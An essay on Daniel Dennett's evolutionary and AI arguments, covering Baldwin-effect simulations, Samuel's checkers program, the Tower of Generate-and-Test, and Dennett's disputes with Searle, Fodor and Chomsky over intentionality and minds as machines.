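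The simulation starts with organisms that can already learn, though. Hinton and Nowlan say in a footnote that organisms must already be able to recognise the right combination when they find it. Dennett tries to minimise this requirement by saying that a mechanical ability to stop searching when something good turns up would be enough. But the simulation doesn't show how even that ability evolved, so it bears only on whether learning speeds up evolution.

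### Running the simulation to the end

Hinton and Nowlan reported that populations without learning never solved the problem. They thought that even if an organism had all the right genes, mating would break up the combination, so the organism would have fewer than one equally good offspring on average. Dennett gives the same reason on pages 77 and 78 for thinking that selection could hardly ever find an isolated peak.

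Santos, Szathmáry and Fontanari (2014), in *Phenotypic Plasticity, the Baldwin Effect, and the Speeding up of Evolution*, found that this was wrong. In the simulation, an offspring copies one parent's genes up to a random cutting point and the other parent's genes after it. Suppose the first parent has all the right genes and the second has random ones. If only the last gene comes from the second parent, the offspring has all the right genes half the time. If the last two do, it has them all a quarter of the time, and so on. Averaged over the 19 possible cutting points, the chance is about 1/19. But the good parent mates about 20 times as often as the others, so on average it has slightly more than one offspring with all the right genes. In a large population, this rises to about two, because the good parent can be either the first or the second parent in a mating.

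Once the right combination appears, it tends to spread. Santos and colleagues ran the simulation 100 times with learning turned off, starting with equal numbers of right and wrong genes. In 14 runs, the right combination took over the whole population within 150 generations.

They also calculated how much learning helped. Hinton and Nowlan's 1,000 organisms, with 1,000 guesses each, did about as well as 100,000 organisms that couldn't learn. Adding an organism therefore helped about as much as adding ten guesses, which makes "almost as much" an exaggeration. Learning is still the better option if ten guesses take fewer resources than raising another animal, as they usually would.

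Dennett had relied on the 1987 work. In *The Baldwin Effect* (2003), he recalled thinking that Hinton and Nowlan, and a commentary by the biologist John Maynard Smith, had clearly shown how and why the effect worked.

Another problem, which Fontanari and Santos (2017) pointed out in *The revival of the Baldwin Effect*, is that the 1987 runs ended while many genes were still learnable. The runs showed that selection favours learning, which is not very surprising, but not that what organisms learn becomes innate. Hinton and Nowlan had themselves noticed that there was little pressure to replace the last few learnable genes, because organisms could make up for them with a few guesses. In one run that Fontanari and Santos describe, every organism had a learnable gene at the same position by generation 91. The simulation has no mutation, so the fully innate version could never evolve after that.

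Fontanari and Santos therefore ran the simulation until the outcome was settled, and repeated it at least 100,000 times for each setting. With learning, the right combination took over with a probability of 0.167. Without learning, they estimated the probability at about 10^−7 by extending a curve from populations that started with more right genes. On these figures, learning makes the right combination more than a million times more likely to take over.

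But that comparison depends heavily on the genes the population starts with, as the results for 1,000 organisms with 20 genes show:

| Genes at the start | Learning | Chance that the right combination takes over | Average generations when it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% right, 25% wrong, 50% learnable | Up to 1,000 guesses | 0.167 | 2,026 |
| 25% right, the rest no help | None | About 10^−7 | – |
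| 50% right, 50% wrong | None | 0.172 | 174 |

The figure of 10^−7 assumes that the learnable genes would have been useless without learning. If half of them had been right instead, the population would have done as well without learning as with it. Which comparison is fairer depends on what the animals' ancestors had before they could learn, and that can't be determined from the simulation. When learnable genes are rare at the start, learning lowers the odds, presumably because a learnable gene is nearly as good as a right one and can replace it by chance. But learning helps a great deal when right genes are rare. Fontanari and Santos estimate that if only a tenth of the genes had been right, learning would have improved the odds by 24 orders of magnitude.

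Learning slows evolution in one sense, as the 2,026 generations in the table might suggest, because organisms that can easily learn a trick gain little from having it built in. But after a few dozen generations, most of the organisms can learn the trick. If lifting means finding good solutions to problems, most of it happens in those early generations. Making the trick innate takes much longer and may not happen.

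Fontanari and Santos also found that about 250 guesses would have given the right combination a better chance of taking over than 1,000 did. With too many guesses, learning becomes so easy that innate knowledge hardly matters. Yet selection among individuals favours those with more guesses. Dennett had similarly argued that sex can be a powerful crane even though selection did not originally favour it for that reason.

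Hinton and Nowlan acknowledged that the effect helps only where the evolutionary search would otherwise be hard. Where every improvement already increases fitness, learning can hide the differences that selection would have acted on. *The Baldwin effect under multi-peaked fitness landscapes* (2012) describes an earlier model in which flexibility sped up evolution when the fitness peak was sharper than a bell curve, but slowed it down when the peak was a bell curve. *Myths and Legends of the Baldwin Effect* adds that inflexibility has advantages too, since an animal that has to learn which snakes are poisonous may die before it learns.

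Cooperation could play the same role as learning. Houghton tested this by putting organisms into random groups of four and counting a group as successful if at least one member had the right gene at each of the 20 positions. The average number of right genes rose quickly to 16 and then more slowly towards 20. At 16, a group already succeeds 97% of the time, so there is little selection pressure to improve further. Houghton doubts that either cooperation or learning could help with the evolution of an organ like the eye, since four animals that each have a small part of an eye still can't see. They are more likely to help with the evolution of behaviour.

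All of this concerns what could happen, and in 2014 Santos and colleagues knew of no clear case in nature. They discuss dark-eyed juncos, small birds whose flexible breeding season helped them establish a new population on the Californian coast. But nobody had shown that the new breeding season became innate, which a Baldwin effect requires. Dennett wrote in 1995 that species whose members learn "will evolve faster". The simulations support a weaker claim, that they will sometimes evolve faster, when a trick is hard to find and enough of the population can learn it.

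### Whether "skyhook" is more than a label

Dennett often accuses others of wanting skyhooks. Philosophy Now's *No Hookers in the Sky for Dennett* lists the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould, the linguist Noam Chomsky and the philosopher John Searle as "sky hookers", although they disagreed with Dennett about quite different things. A critic could fairly suspect that the label only means that someone thinks Darwinism explains less than Dennett does.

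Gould is the best case for this suspicion. He thought biologists relied too much on natural selection and should pay more attention to other causes, such as chance and the constraints imposed by how bodies develop. In *Evolution*, he complained that Dennett had devoted his longest chapter to a caricature of Gould's ideas in defence of "Darwinian fundamentalism". Dennett replied in The New York Review of Books that the fundamentalist was a caricature Gould had created. In a review on Douban, a reader gives a better diagnosis than either of them, which is that Gould mostly wanted to add more kinds of crane.

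Dennett's definition supports the reader, because a skyhook has to be "mind-first", and neither an asteroid nor a constraint on how embryos grow is a mind. Some of what Gould emphasised isn't a crane either, since a chance extinction needn't speed up any design work. Dennett's claim that Gould yearns for skyhooks is a guess about Gould's motive, which no discovery in biology could confirm or refute.

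A more general complaint, and a true one, is that nothing could ever prove that a skyhook exists, because if biologists can't explain some organ, Dennett can always say that they haven't found the crane yet. But specific claims about skyhooks can still be proved false. The claim that only a mind could have produced a particular design is wrong if a mindless process can produce it. Dennett's favourite example is Baldwin, who looked for a larger role for the mind and found something that a simple program can imitate. Claims about cranes can be tested in the ordinary way. The yeast experiment could have shown that sex made no difference, and the simulations did show that learning sometimes makes things worse.

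The claim that there are no skyhooks anywhere is better understood as a research policy. Dennett comes close to saying this on page 82, where he describes good reductionism as the commitment to doing science without accepting mysteries or miracles at the outset. The policy has worked very well in biology, which is a good reason to keep following it. But its success so far doesn't rule out an exception, and critics who think there is one usually point to the human mind.

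## Where Dennett placed artificial intelligence

Dennett thought evolution had produced the human mind too, which is why he wrote so much about computers in his book about Darwin. If evolution built minds from parts that understand nothing, then minds must work mechanically, and people could in principle build one too. On pages 205 and 206 he describes evolution and artificial intelligence as two paths to what philosophers call intentionality, the "aboutness" of thoughts, words and maps. A map of Paris, for example, is about Paris.

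The evolutionary path took billions of years. The earliest living things behaved only roughly as if they had purposes, and their descendants came to have real ones, with no single step at which purpose appeared. The path of artificial intelligence concerns how a mind works at a given moment. A brain has parts that each do a small job in a slightly intelligent way. Those parts are made of simpler parts, and so on down to molecules that are plainly machines. AI researchers build such parts to try to find out how they could add up to a mind.

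Dennett jokes that if Darwin was right, your very distant grandmother was a robot, by which he means a large self-copying molecule. Descending from a robot doesn't make you one, any more than having fish among your ancestors makes you a fish. But he thinks you are also made of robots, so if you can really think, something made of robots can really think.

Dennett noticed that people who disliked one of these paths often disliked the other. In 1978 he hosted a debate at Tufts in which Noam Chomsky and the philosopher Jerry Fodor attacked AI, while Roger Schank and the computer scientist Terry Winograd defended it. In the passage that Language Log quotes, Chomsky conceded that Schank might be right, and that people might understand conversation using hundreds or thousands of makeshift devices. But he thought psychology would then be uninteresting, because it would have neither deep laws like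 those of physics nor the complete lawlessness that would leave it to novelists. Marvin Minsky replied that Chomsky had missed another interesting possibility, that psychology could be like engineering.

Dennett came to believe that a distaste for engineering explained much of the hostility to both AI and Darwinism. He may have been right about some of his opponents, but people who dislike a conclusion can still have good arguments against it. His case depends more on his examples than on this explanation of his opponents' motives.

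### Samuel's checkers player

Dennett uses Arthur Samuel's checkers program on pages 207 to 212 to answer the common claim that a computer can only do what its programmer tells it to do. Samuel, a researcher at IBM, wrote his first checkers program in 1952 and had a version that could learn by 1955. He ran the program at night on idle computers.

Checkers is too big a game to search completely. Samuel estimated that it contained about 10^40 choices, so a machine that examined three every billionth of a second would need 10^21 centuries. The program could look only a little way ahead, and it needed some way to judge the positions it found there. Samuel first had it store positions it had already met, but this helped less and less as the store grew. He then gave it a scoring formula and let it improve the formula itself. In outline, the formula was

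score = w₁t₁ + w₂t₂ + … + w₁₆t₁₆

where each t measures some feature of the position, such as how freely the pieces can move, and each w is the weight the program gives to that feature. Samuel wrote 38 of these terms. Some were sensible and others were little more than guesses. Sixteen were in use at any time, and the rest waited in reserve.

Two copies of Samuel's checkers program played each other. Alpha adjusted its weights after every move and replaced terms that seemed unimportant with terms from the reserve. Beta used whichever version had won the last game. The program began with an arbitrary set of equally weighted terms and played extremely badly while it discarded and replaced 29 of them. Fourteen games later, some fairly good amateurs found it "tricky but beatable". It eventually became much better than Samuel, and in 1962 it beat Robert Nealey, whom Dennett describes as a checkers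 champion. By then Samuel could not follow how parts of it worked.

Dennett treats the saying about programmers as a modern form of Locke's belief that only minds can design. Samuel's program is a good counterexample, because he couldn't have told it how to play better than he did. But Dennett exaggerates when he says that it improved by "a strikingly classical process of Darwinian evolution". Letting the winner of each game set the standard for the next does resemble selection, but Alpha made its adjustments in response to what had just happened in the game, which looks more like an animal learning from experience than like random mutation.

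Dennett reports that Samuel also did much of the work himself. Samuel wrote the terms, and he had to rescue the program and repair the fault when it got stuck in loops or fell into traps. Dennett also reports that enthusiasm for such programs soon faded, because attempts to extend the method to harder problems suggested that it had worked mainly due to the simplicity of checkers. Dennett thought the approach would revive when computers improved, and by 1995 he could point to the genetic algorithms of John Holland, who had worked with Samuel. Genetic algorithms breed solutions to engineering problems by simulated evolution.

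### Four kinds of creature

Learning and evolution may be so easy to confuse because they share a method. In his thirteenth chapter, Dennett arranges creatures in a "Tower of Generate-and-Test". All of them produce candidates and keep the ones that pass some test, but those on higher floors do it more efficiently. He admits on page 373 that the scheme is outrageously oversimplified.

Darwinian creatures, whose behaviour is fixed at birth, are on the ground floor. Natural selection does all the generating and testing. A badly designed organism can't improve, so the only remedy is for it to die and others to take its place.

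Skinnerian creatures, named after the psychologist B. F. Skinner, can change during their lives by trying one action after another and repeating whatever brings a reward. This is useful only if evolution has already given them a sense of reward that usually favours actions that are good for them. The method is also dangerous, because a creature can't learn from a fatal mistake.

Popperian creatures reduce the danger by testing actions in their heads first. The name comes from the philosopher Karl Popper, who said that this ability lets our hypotheses die in our place. It requires an inner environment that contains information about the outer one but isn't a copy of it, since an imagined hot stove doesn't burn an imagined finger. Dennett thinks that fish, reptiles, birds and mammals all do some of this testing, and that purely Skinnerian creatures, if there are any, are probably simple invertebrates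 such as sea slugs.

Finally, Gregorian creatures furnish their inner environments with tools that others have designed. The psychologist Richard Gregory pointed out that a pair of scissors is a source of intelligence as well as a product of it, because it lets its owner do clever things without having to invent scissors. Dennett thinks words are the most important of these tools. They let people use the results of searches that others carried out, perhaps centuries earlier, and help them think about how to think.

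The tower supports Dennett's view that intelligence doesn't need a skyhook. Each floor is a crane that the floors below made possible, and each moves more of the testing to where mistakes do less harm. Nothing in the description of a floor requires its inhabitants to be alive, and Samuel's program fits on several floors at once. It tried out moves internally before playing them, changed how it played based on the results, and used terms that a human had designed.

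Two creatures can produce the same thing in very different ways. A child could watch a weaverbird build its nest and then weave an identical one, step by step. Dennett thinks the bird probably follows a set of simple routines, each with only as much information as it needs, whereas the child has some idea of the whole project and could improvise if something went wrong. Someone who saw only the nests couldn't tell which builder understood what it was doing. The same difficulty arises with machines, whose performance is much easier to see than its causes.

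### A robot that guards a sleeper

A critic could accept all of this and still say that a machine's purposes belong to its makers. On this view, Samuel wanted to win at checkers, but his program didn't want anything. Philosophers call this derived intentionality, as opposed to the original intentionality that people are supposed to have. Dennett tries to undermine the distinction with a story on pages 422 to 427.

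Suppose you want to see the twenty-fifth century, so you arrange to sleep in a freezing capsule until 2401. The capsule will need power and protection for about four hundred years. You could fix it in one well-chosen place, like a plant, but then it couldn't get away if somebody built a road there. So you put it inside a giant robot that can move around, find energy and avoid danger.

You will be unconscious the whole time, so the robot has to make its own plans. Other sleepers have robots too, which compete with yours for energy. Some might make good partners and others might be parasites, and yours will have to judge quickly which are which. You can't foresee its circumstances well enough to program the right response to each one. You can only give it the ultimate goal of keeping you alive and let it work out lesser goals as it goes.

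Those lesser goals might occupy it for a century at a time, and some might be bad for you. Another robot might persuade it to put some other mission ahead of yours. All of its preferences would have developed from the ones you gave it, but that wouldn't guarantee they still served you.

Someone who thinks artifacts have only derived intentionality must say that every meaning in the robot comes from you, however far the robot strays from your wishes. Dennett replies that the same reasoning applies to you. He uses Richard Dawkins's description of organisms as survival machines, which natural selection built to preserve genes until they could be copied. If the robot's purposes are only derived from you, then yours are only derived from your genes. Most people won't accept that about themselves, so Dennett thinks they should accept that a sufficiently capable robot could have purposes of its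 own.

The story is better at showing that having a maker, or an assigned goal, doesn't by itself prevent something from having its own purposes than at showing what would be enough for it to have them. Dennett stipulates a robot with all the necessary abilities, so someone who thinks a mind needs something more, as the philosopher John Searle does, can say that the robot lacks it. The philosopher Fred Dretske suggested to Dennett that an artifact could acquire original intentionality but could not be created with it. Dennett agreed that a record of dealing with the world is good evidence of real understanding, but he thought the ability to respond flexibly to new situations mattered more than any particular history.

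### The space of all programs

Dennett also described a library of programs, the Library of Toshiba, on pages 437 to 443. It contains every string of 0s and 1s up to eight million digits long, which is one megabyte. He imagines running each string on his old laptop, a Toshiba T-1200. The number of strings has about 2.4 million digits. Nearly all of them would do nothing, just as nearly all the sequences in the Library of Mendel would build nothing alive. The rest include word processors, chess programs and a great many useful programs that nobody has written. Useful programs are so rare that finding one takes a lot of R and D, which is why people can get rich selling software.

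The library is part of Dennett's answer to the physicist Roger Penrose, who had used a theorem of Kurt Gödel's to argue that mathematicians' minds could not be running programs. The theorem implies that no program in the library can prove every truth of arithmetic without contradicting itself. But it doesn't rule out a program that is very good at recognising mathematical truths and occasionally makes mistakes, as mathematicians do.

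Dennett uses chess to show that a program can play well without being guaranteed to win. A simple recipe for perfect chess is to write out every possible game, mark the result of each, and work backwards to the opening move. Nobody could finish this, and there may be no practical recipe for perfect play. Yet the chess programs on his laptop beat him every time. They were guaranteed to make legal moves and complete their search, but not to win. AI researchers had been writing programs that take such calculated risks since Samuel.

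Dennett adds that if a brain runs a program, it is a program for staying alive. The ability to do mathematics would be a by-product, much as eyes can tell italics from ordinary type although they didn't evolve for reading. The program could also be far too complicated for its owner to recognise, so a mathematician seeming to just see the answer is not evidence that no program is running.

This shows only that Gödel's theorem does not exclude intelligent programs from the library, not that the library contains one or that anyone could find it. Dennett thinks such programs exist because evolution has already produced brains, and he sees no sign that brains do anything a program could not.

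### Who wrote Spamlet?

In 1995 Dennett expected computers to soon beat the best human chess players, and two years later IBM's Deep Blue defeated the world champion, Garry Kasparov. In his presidential address to the American Philosophical Association, *In Darwin's Wake, Where Am I?* (2001), Dennett asked who deserved credit for the victory. His answer depends on his view that a mind is "a crane, made of cranes, made of cranes".

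Dennett begins with an invented case in which Dr Frankenstein builds a creature called Spakesheare, which writes a play called *Spamlet*. He says the play's authorship depends on where the design work took place, not on whether the creature is made of flesh or silicon. If Frankenstein wrote the play and stored it in the creature's memory, then Frankenstein is the author and Spakesheare is a fancy word processor. That would hardly change if Spakesheare ran a spelling check before typing the play out, because choosing among versions that differ by a single character is copy-editing. A book of a million characters, drawn from a set of 100, has about a hundred million versions that differ from it by one character.

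Now suppose Frankenstein gives Spakesheare false memories of evenings at the theatre and unhappy love affairs, along with a strong desire to write a play. Something on the news prompts it to start. It searches its memory for material, tries out combinations, discards most of them and finishes with a play that Frankenstein could not have predicted. Dennett thinks Spakesheare is the author in this case, because most of the search took place inside it.

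Dennett credited Deep Blue, rather than Murray Campbell and the rest of the IBM team, with beating Kasparov at chess, because none of them could have designed a winning game against him. Many people objected that the machine won by brute force while Kasparov used insight. Dennett replied that "insight" only means that Kasparov couldn't say how he found his moves. Kasparov's brain also has to search. It ignores huge numbers of possibilities that Deep Blue had to check, but its individual neurons know nothing about chess. Both players also relied heavily on other people's work, which Deep Blue got from its programmers and Kasparov got from coaches, books and earlier players. Bobby Fischer had proposed shuffling the pieces on the back row before each game, which would make most memorised openings useless. Dennett wasn't sure whether this would hurt people or computers more.

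His other real example was EMI, a program by the composer David Cope. Cope wanted something to help him when he was stuck, but EMI came to do more and more of the composing. When Cope gave it music by Bach or Mozart, it produced new pieces in the same style, and it could blend the styles of several composers. Some of its music fooled music professors. An imitation Puccini aria brought a lump to Dennett's throat, though he admitted Puccini affects him very easily. He concluded that Cope had not composed EMI's music, just as Campbell had not beaten Kasparov.

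Dennett is right that authorship can be shared and that it comes in degrees. People have long accepted this about paintings from Rubens's studio. But his method requires comparing the R and D done inside a machine with the R and D that went into building it, and nobody has a way to measure that. The comparison is easy at the extremes he describes but harder for EMI, whose imitations depended on Cope's work and on centuries of work by the composers it imitated. His reply about Kasparov shows only that nobody had found a fundamental difference between human and computer chess players. When he spoke, too little was known about how Kasparov's brain chose moves to establish that there was no such difference.

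Dennett used these examples to support a larger claim, that one set of principles could explain both a beehive and Bach's *St Matthew Passion*. He argued that this is less absurd than it seems because many sorts of mind lie between bees and Bach, including copycat minds and minds that produce clever pastiche, and each differs only slightly from its neighbours. EMI was useful to him because it seemed to belong somewhere in the middle. He acknowledged that nobody had yet built an artificial playwright worth taking seriously.

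### Competence without comprehension

Dennett later condensed the argument into a slogan, writing in *A Perfect and Beautiful Machine*, his 2012 article for The Atlantic, that Darwin and Turing had both discovered "competence without comprehension". In *Comment on Schliesser* (2018), he called their two inversions of reasoning "a pair of sibling species".

Before Turing, computers were people, many of them women with degrees in mathematics, and people assumed that they had to understand arithmetic to do their jobs. Turing saw that what a human computer did next depended only on the symbol in front of her and her current state of mind. A machine with a fixed set of internal states, and a rule for each combination of state and symbol, can do the same calculation without understanding any of it. Dennett wrote in 2009 that Turing had opened up a huge Design Space of information processing and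 had foreseen a path through it from "Absolute Ignorance" to artificial intelligence. Each step would do a small amount of lifting, as in evolution. Dennett proposed the name "mind creationists" for people who deny that the path exists.

Animals provide many examples of the same thing. A newly hatched cuckoo pushes its host's eggs out of the nest. It has a good reason to do this, since it will get more food, but it doesn't need to know the reason. Dennett thinks people often credit animals with more understanding than they have, and then overcorrect by crediting them with too little.

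Dennett thought that comprehension itself consists of competences, so his slogan "competence without comprehension" didn't mean that machines will only ever have competence. He expected that as a system's abilities grow, it would become less convincing to insist that it understands nothing. This is reasonable if understanding comes in degrees, but it doesn't settle how much any particular machine understands, since a weaverbird and a child could build the same nest with different degrees of understanding.

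Christian Research Institute's *Dennett's Project* says Dennett used the slogan in his 2017 book, *From Bacteria to Bach and Back*, alongside the Darwinian and Skinnerian creatures from 1995. Bacteria solve problems without comprehension, and the later kinds of creature lead gradually towards comprehension. The Economist's *How humans became intelligent* explains the book's comparison between computers that calculate without understanding arithmetic and animals that act without understanding why.

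### Designing from the bottom up

Since competence can arise without comprehension, a product doesn't reveal how much its maker understood. Dennett liked to show photographs of an Australian termite mound and Antoni Gaudí's Sagrada Família, a church in Barcelona, because they look very similar. *If brains are computers what kind of computers are they*, the transcript of a talk he gave at Oxford in 2013, explains how they differ. The termites have no plan and no leader. They build the mound by each responding to what is nearby, which Dennett calls bottom-up design. Gaudí worked from the top down, with drawings and manifestos, and gave orders to people who gave orders to others.

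But Gaudí's brain consisted of billions of neurons that understood even less than termites do, and none of them was in charge. Dennett's explanation was that culture had filled it with thinking tools, as in the Gregorian creatures. So bottom-up processes eventually produced a top-down designer. According to The New York Review of Books, the 2017 book has a similar idea, comparing our impressions of faces and tastes to the icons on a computer screen. A designer created the icons, but evolution produced nearly all of the impressions.

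The two kinds of design also shade into each other. In the Oxford talk, Dennett placed examples on three scales: how much the designer understands, how local or global the control is, and how random or directed the search is. He mentioned a French philosopher's remark that builders of Breton fishing boats copy the ones that come back. The sea selects the boats, so they improve even if the builders' theories about them are wrong. Dennett thought that human culture began with a lot of design of this kind and has gradually moved towards Gaudí's kind.

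Most of the software that people used in 2013 was at the other end of these scales, and Dennett thought this made them underestimate computers. They saw, correctly, that the brain was nothing like a word processor. He suggested that the main difference was competition. An ordinary program gives every part the power and memory it needs, like a centrally planned economy, while the brain is more like a free market because neurons that go unused die. If an experimenter sews two of a monkey's fingers together for a few weeks, the separate brain areas that represented them shrink into one, and neurons that used to serve those fingers take on other functions.

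Dennett took this idea partly from the anthropologist Terrence Deacon, whose book he thought important although he disagreed with it. Deacon objected that AI researchers leave energy supply, self-repair and reproduction for later. A chess program, for example, gets its power from a wall socket. Deacon thought a machine designed without regard to those problems would have the wrong structure for a mind. One reader of the transcript replied that programmers could write software whose parts compete, and that nobody had shown why ordinary hardware couldn't run it. That seems a fair reply about competition, but it doesn't address Deacon's point about energy and repair.

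*Top down intelligent design* disputes the contrast between software and evolution, arguing that software evolves along with the people who use it and that calling it top-down design repeats the mistake Dennett warned against.

Deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, is closer to the termites on Dennett's scale of comprehension. Engineers choose the network's structure and what it should learn to do, but the numbers that determine its behaviour come from a long series of small adjustments during training. The engineers may not understand the result. The search is directed rather than random, but it involves little comprehension of the details.

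*Daniel Dennett* (2017), a post on a blog about memetics, reports that Dennett expected an age of "post-intelligent design", in which our systems become too complicated for us to comprehend and we return to evolution to understand and manage them. The blogger thinks this is a bad idea and expects people to use machine intelligence instead. The two proposals may differ little in practice if the machine intelligence itself comes from training that nobody can follow in detail.

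Dennett did not expect machines to take over soon. In *The Singularity* (2015), he wrote that the idea had the marks of an urban legend.

Dennett's claim that minds and machines belong to one history has lasted longer than the programs he used to illustrate it. In 2025 Language Log called his remark about AI and its "evil twin" still relevant, and explained it as the idea that the mind may be a collection of gadgets that evolved through learning in genes, brains and culture. Others have expressed similar views. Blaise Agüera y Arcas's *What Is Intelligence?* (2025) treats life and intelligence as forms of computation. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, which trains programs by reward, has described a transition from replicated beings to designed ones. Dennett would have drawn that contrast less sharply, because he thought the designers were themselves products of replication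 and still did much of their designing by trial and error.

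## The objection that minds are sources of design and not products of it

In *Chomsky Contra Darwin*, part of his thirteenth chapter, Dennett wrote that hostility to AI "and its evil twin, Darwinism" lay just beneath the surface of much influential philosophy. AI researchers hold that a mind could consist of automata, and Darwin's theory implies that our minds descended from them. Dennett thought it was hard to accept that minds descended from automata but deny that they could consist of them, because anything descended from automata would seem to be a much fancier automaton. Someone who insists that real thought can't come from mindless machinery therefore has reason to dislike both AI and Darwinism. Dennett liked both, so "evil" presumably describes how they look to people who fear them.

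Dennett's main examples were the philosophers John Searle and Jerry Fodor, the linguist Noam Chomsky and the physicist Roger Penrose, who agreed on very little else.

### Whether selection can give anything a purpose

In *Theory of Mind and Darwin's Legacy* (2014), Searle restates a thought experiment he published in 1980. Someone who knows no Chinese follows a program's instructions for answering questions in Chinese. The answers might all be right, but the person still wouldn't understand Chinese. Searle concludes that running a program is not enough for thinking, because a program consists entirely of rules for manipulating symbols, whereas thoughts are about things.

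Searle thinks his second argument is deeper. Money, unlike a mountain, exists only because people treat it as such, and Searle puts computation in the same class as money. The electrical events inside a calculator count as adding only because someone can read the result as a sum. Consciousness can't depend on an observer in this way, since the observer would already have to be conscious. If Searle is right, computation depends on consciousness, and explaining consciousness as computation reverses that order.

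He says the same about biological functions. In a 1992 passage that Dennett quotes, Searle says that the heart has various effects but no functions, and that we call pumping blood its function because we value what the pumping does. *Screwdriver Philosophy*, a paper on Searle's account of tools, also attributes to him the general view that every function depends on the values of conscious beings. On this view, natural selection can't give anything a real purpose, so it can't produce meaning by first producing purposes, which is how Dennett thinks meaning arose.

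Dennett replies that on Searle's view, a biologist who thinks an eagle's wings are for flying is no closer to the truth than one who thinks they are racks for displaying feathers. Searle would also have to reject Paley's premise that living things contain functioning devices that need explaining.

Dennett's fuller answer, on pages 404 to 409, begins with an American vending machine that goes into a certain state when it accepts a quarter. Sometimes a worthless slug puts it into the same state. Only the purposes of the machine's makers and users make the quarter a success and the slug a mistake, so this is a clear case of derived intentionality. Dennett then imagines the machine moved to Panama, where quarter-balboas minted between 1966 and 1984 are indistinguishable from US quarters to a standard vending machine. Nothing inside the machine changes, but a quarter-balboa is now the right coin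 and a US quarter counts as a slug. If the new owners chose the machine because it could detect quarter-balboas, it is right the first time it accepts one. If it arrived by accident, people might fall into the habit of relying on it, and it would then have acquired a function that nobody consciously gave it.

Next, Dennett replaces the machine with a frog, and its owners with natural selection. A frog's eye responds to small dark moving spots, which are usually flies, and the response triggers its tongue. Suppose zookeepers rescue some frogs and feed them by launching food pellets past them. Frogs that are better at detecting pellets leave more offspring, and the eye eventually becomes a pellet detector, though at no exact moment.

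He then turns to people, using a thought experiment by the philosopher Hilary Putnam. In it, you wake up on a planet just like Earth except that its "horses" are another kind of animal. Putnam thinks you say something false when you call one a horse. Dennett asks how long you would have to live there before that statement became true. He thinks the meanings in our heads depend on circumstances and shift gradually, as the frog's do, and that original intentionality of the kind Searle wants doesn't exist.

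Dennett has the stronger argument about functions. Eagles have wings partly because wings kept their ancestors in the air, and this would be true even if nobody had ever thought about eagles. Searle could accept this history and still object to the word "function", but then the disagreement would be mostly about wording. In 2014 Searle credited Darwin with a "functional level" of explanation, which specifies the advantage a trait provides.

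Meaning is more difficult. Searle's Chinese room leaves open whether programs can understand, because the person following the instructions is only one part of the system, and no single neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain understands Chinese either. Dennett's stories also leave the question open. A history of selection can explain why a frog has eyes and what counts as an error in them, without explaining why the frog should be aware of anything. Searle says nobody has an adequate theory of that awareness. Les Reid, in an admiring review of Dennett's book for Philosophy Now, admitted that he still felt an unbridgeable gap between first-person experience and any description from outside.

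### What the frog's eye is for

Dennett's frog example depends on the idea that selection can determine what a trait is for. In *Deconstructing Dennett Darwin*, Fodor (1996) doubted Dennett's assumptions about how minds evolved and denied that Dennett's account of adaptation could explain intentionality even if they were right. He later explained the difficulty at length in *Against Darwinism*.

Suppose nearly all the small black things flying around a pond are flies. A frog that snaps at flies and a frog that snaps at small black things will eat the same food and leave the same number of offspring, so selection can't favour one over the other. Yet catching flies and catching small black things are different functions.

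The difference would show up if most of the black things were airgun pellets. Fodor thinks only two sorts of fact could determine what selection would have favoured in that case. One is the intention of whoever is selecting. If Granny breeds zinnias to sell at the market, she is selecting for price, even if the zinnias that sell best also have the most elaborate roots. But nobody does the selecting in nature. The other is a law about which traits win. Fodor doubts there are any such laws, because being big or green helps some creatures and harms others, depending on their surroundings and other traits. He concludes that the theory of natural selection can't explain why organisms have the traits they do.

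The claim that selection can't determine purposes threatens Dennett's account of design as well as his theory of meaning. He distinguishes design from mere order by saying that design serves a purpose, so if the claim is right, selection can't produce design in his sense.

Stevan Harnad, a cognitive scientist, replied in *On Fodor on Darwinian Evolution* that breeding is just a special case of natural selection, in which a dog's survival depends on breeders' tastes rather than predators' tastes. One of Fodor's own footnotes contains a better answer. The philosopher Elliott Sober imagines a filter with round holes and a batch of pebbles in which all the round ones happen to be red. Only red pebbles get through, but the filter sorts by shape. Fodor agrees, and says this follows from how the mechanism works. He thinks natural selection is different because it involves competition. But competing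 frogs have mechanisms too. A frog gets its energy from digesting the fly, not from the fly's colour, and a frog with a stomach full of airgun pellets will starve. We can find this out through physiology, without appealing to an intention or a general law about which traits win.

A smaller problem is that the signal from the frog's eye could mean "food", "fly" or "spot", since the frog needs food but its eye responds to dark spots. Dennett says on page 408 that where the history of selection doesn't settle the matter, there is no fact about what the signal really means. He thinks evolution needs this looseness, because if frogs' eyes hadn't differed slightly in what set them off, selection would have had no differences to act on when the pellets arrived. The philosopher Ruth Millikan, one of his closest allies, disagrees. In *Reading Mother Nature's Mind* (2021), she traces their differences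 to his view that there is always some freedom in how we interpret purposes, whether nature's or a person's.

This vagueness is easier to accept in frogs than in people. Someone can believe that Venus is the morning star without believing that it is the evening star, and Fodor expects a theory of the mind to account for such distinctions. *Darwin's Algorithm, Natural Selective History, and Intentionality Naturalized* (2020) attributes much of the quarrel to the two men's different ideas of what a theory of intentionality must explain. Fodor's argument therefore looks weak as an objection to biology, but he may still be right that selection alone doesn't explain how human thoughts can be so specific.

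Dennett and Fodor were still arguing in letters that appear in Leiter Reports' *Fodor v. Dennett on Adaptationism* (2007). Dennett pointed out that spandrels, the architectural by-products that biologists use as a metaphor for useless side effects of selection, exist only because of arches that were selected. Fodor replied that arches have an architect, and that he was asking what happens when there isn't one. Dennett also suggested that Fodor was afraid a science of the mind would leave no room for values, and Fodor, incredulous, asked where he had got that idea.

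### Language and engineering

Fodor sided with Chomsky in the 1978 debate at Tufts. In Dennett's account, they began by accusing Roger Schank of a basic conceptual mistake. Schank was trying to represent in a computer the jumble of trivial knowledge that people use to follow a conversation. Chomsky only later fell back on complaining that such a psychology would be dull and that he would rather read Jane Austen. Minsky's comparison with engineering was a good reply because something can lack elegant laws and still have parts whose functions we can study.

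Chomsky had some reason to hope for more. He had founded modern linguistics by giving grammar a precise mathematical treatment. Dennett admits that Chomsky was always right to call the computer models of the mind too simple, but complains that he also discouraged people from trying simple models first. One reader of Language Log, who took an AI course in the 1980s where Schank's ideas were circulating, thinks that Schank and Chomsky were probably both wrong about many important things. That seems likely, since today's chatbots converse fluently even though nobody wrote out their everyday knowledge by hand, as Schank tried to do, or derived their abilities from a few deep laws.

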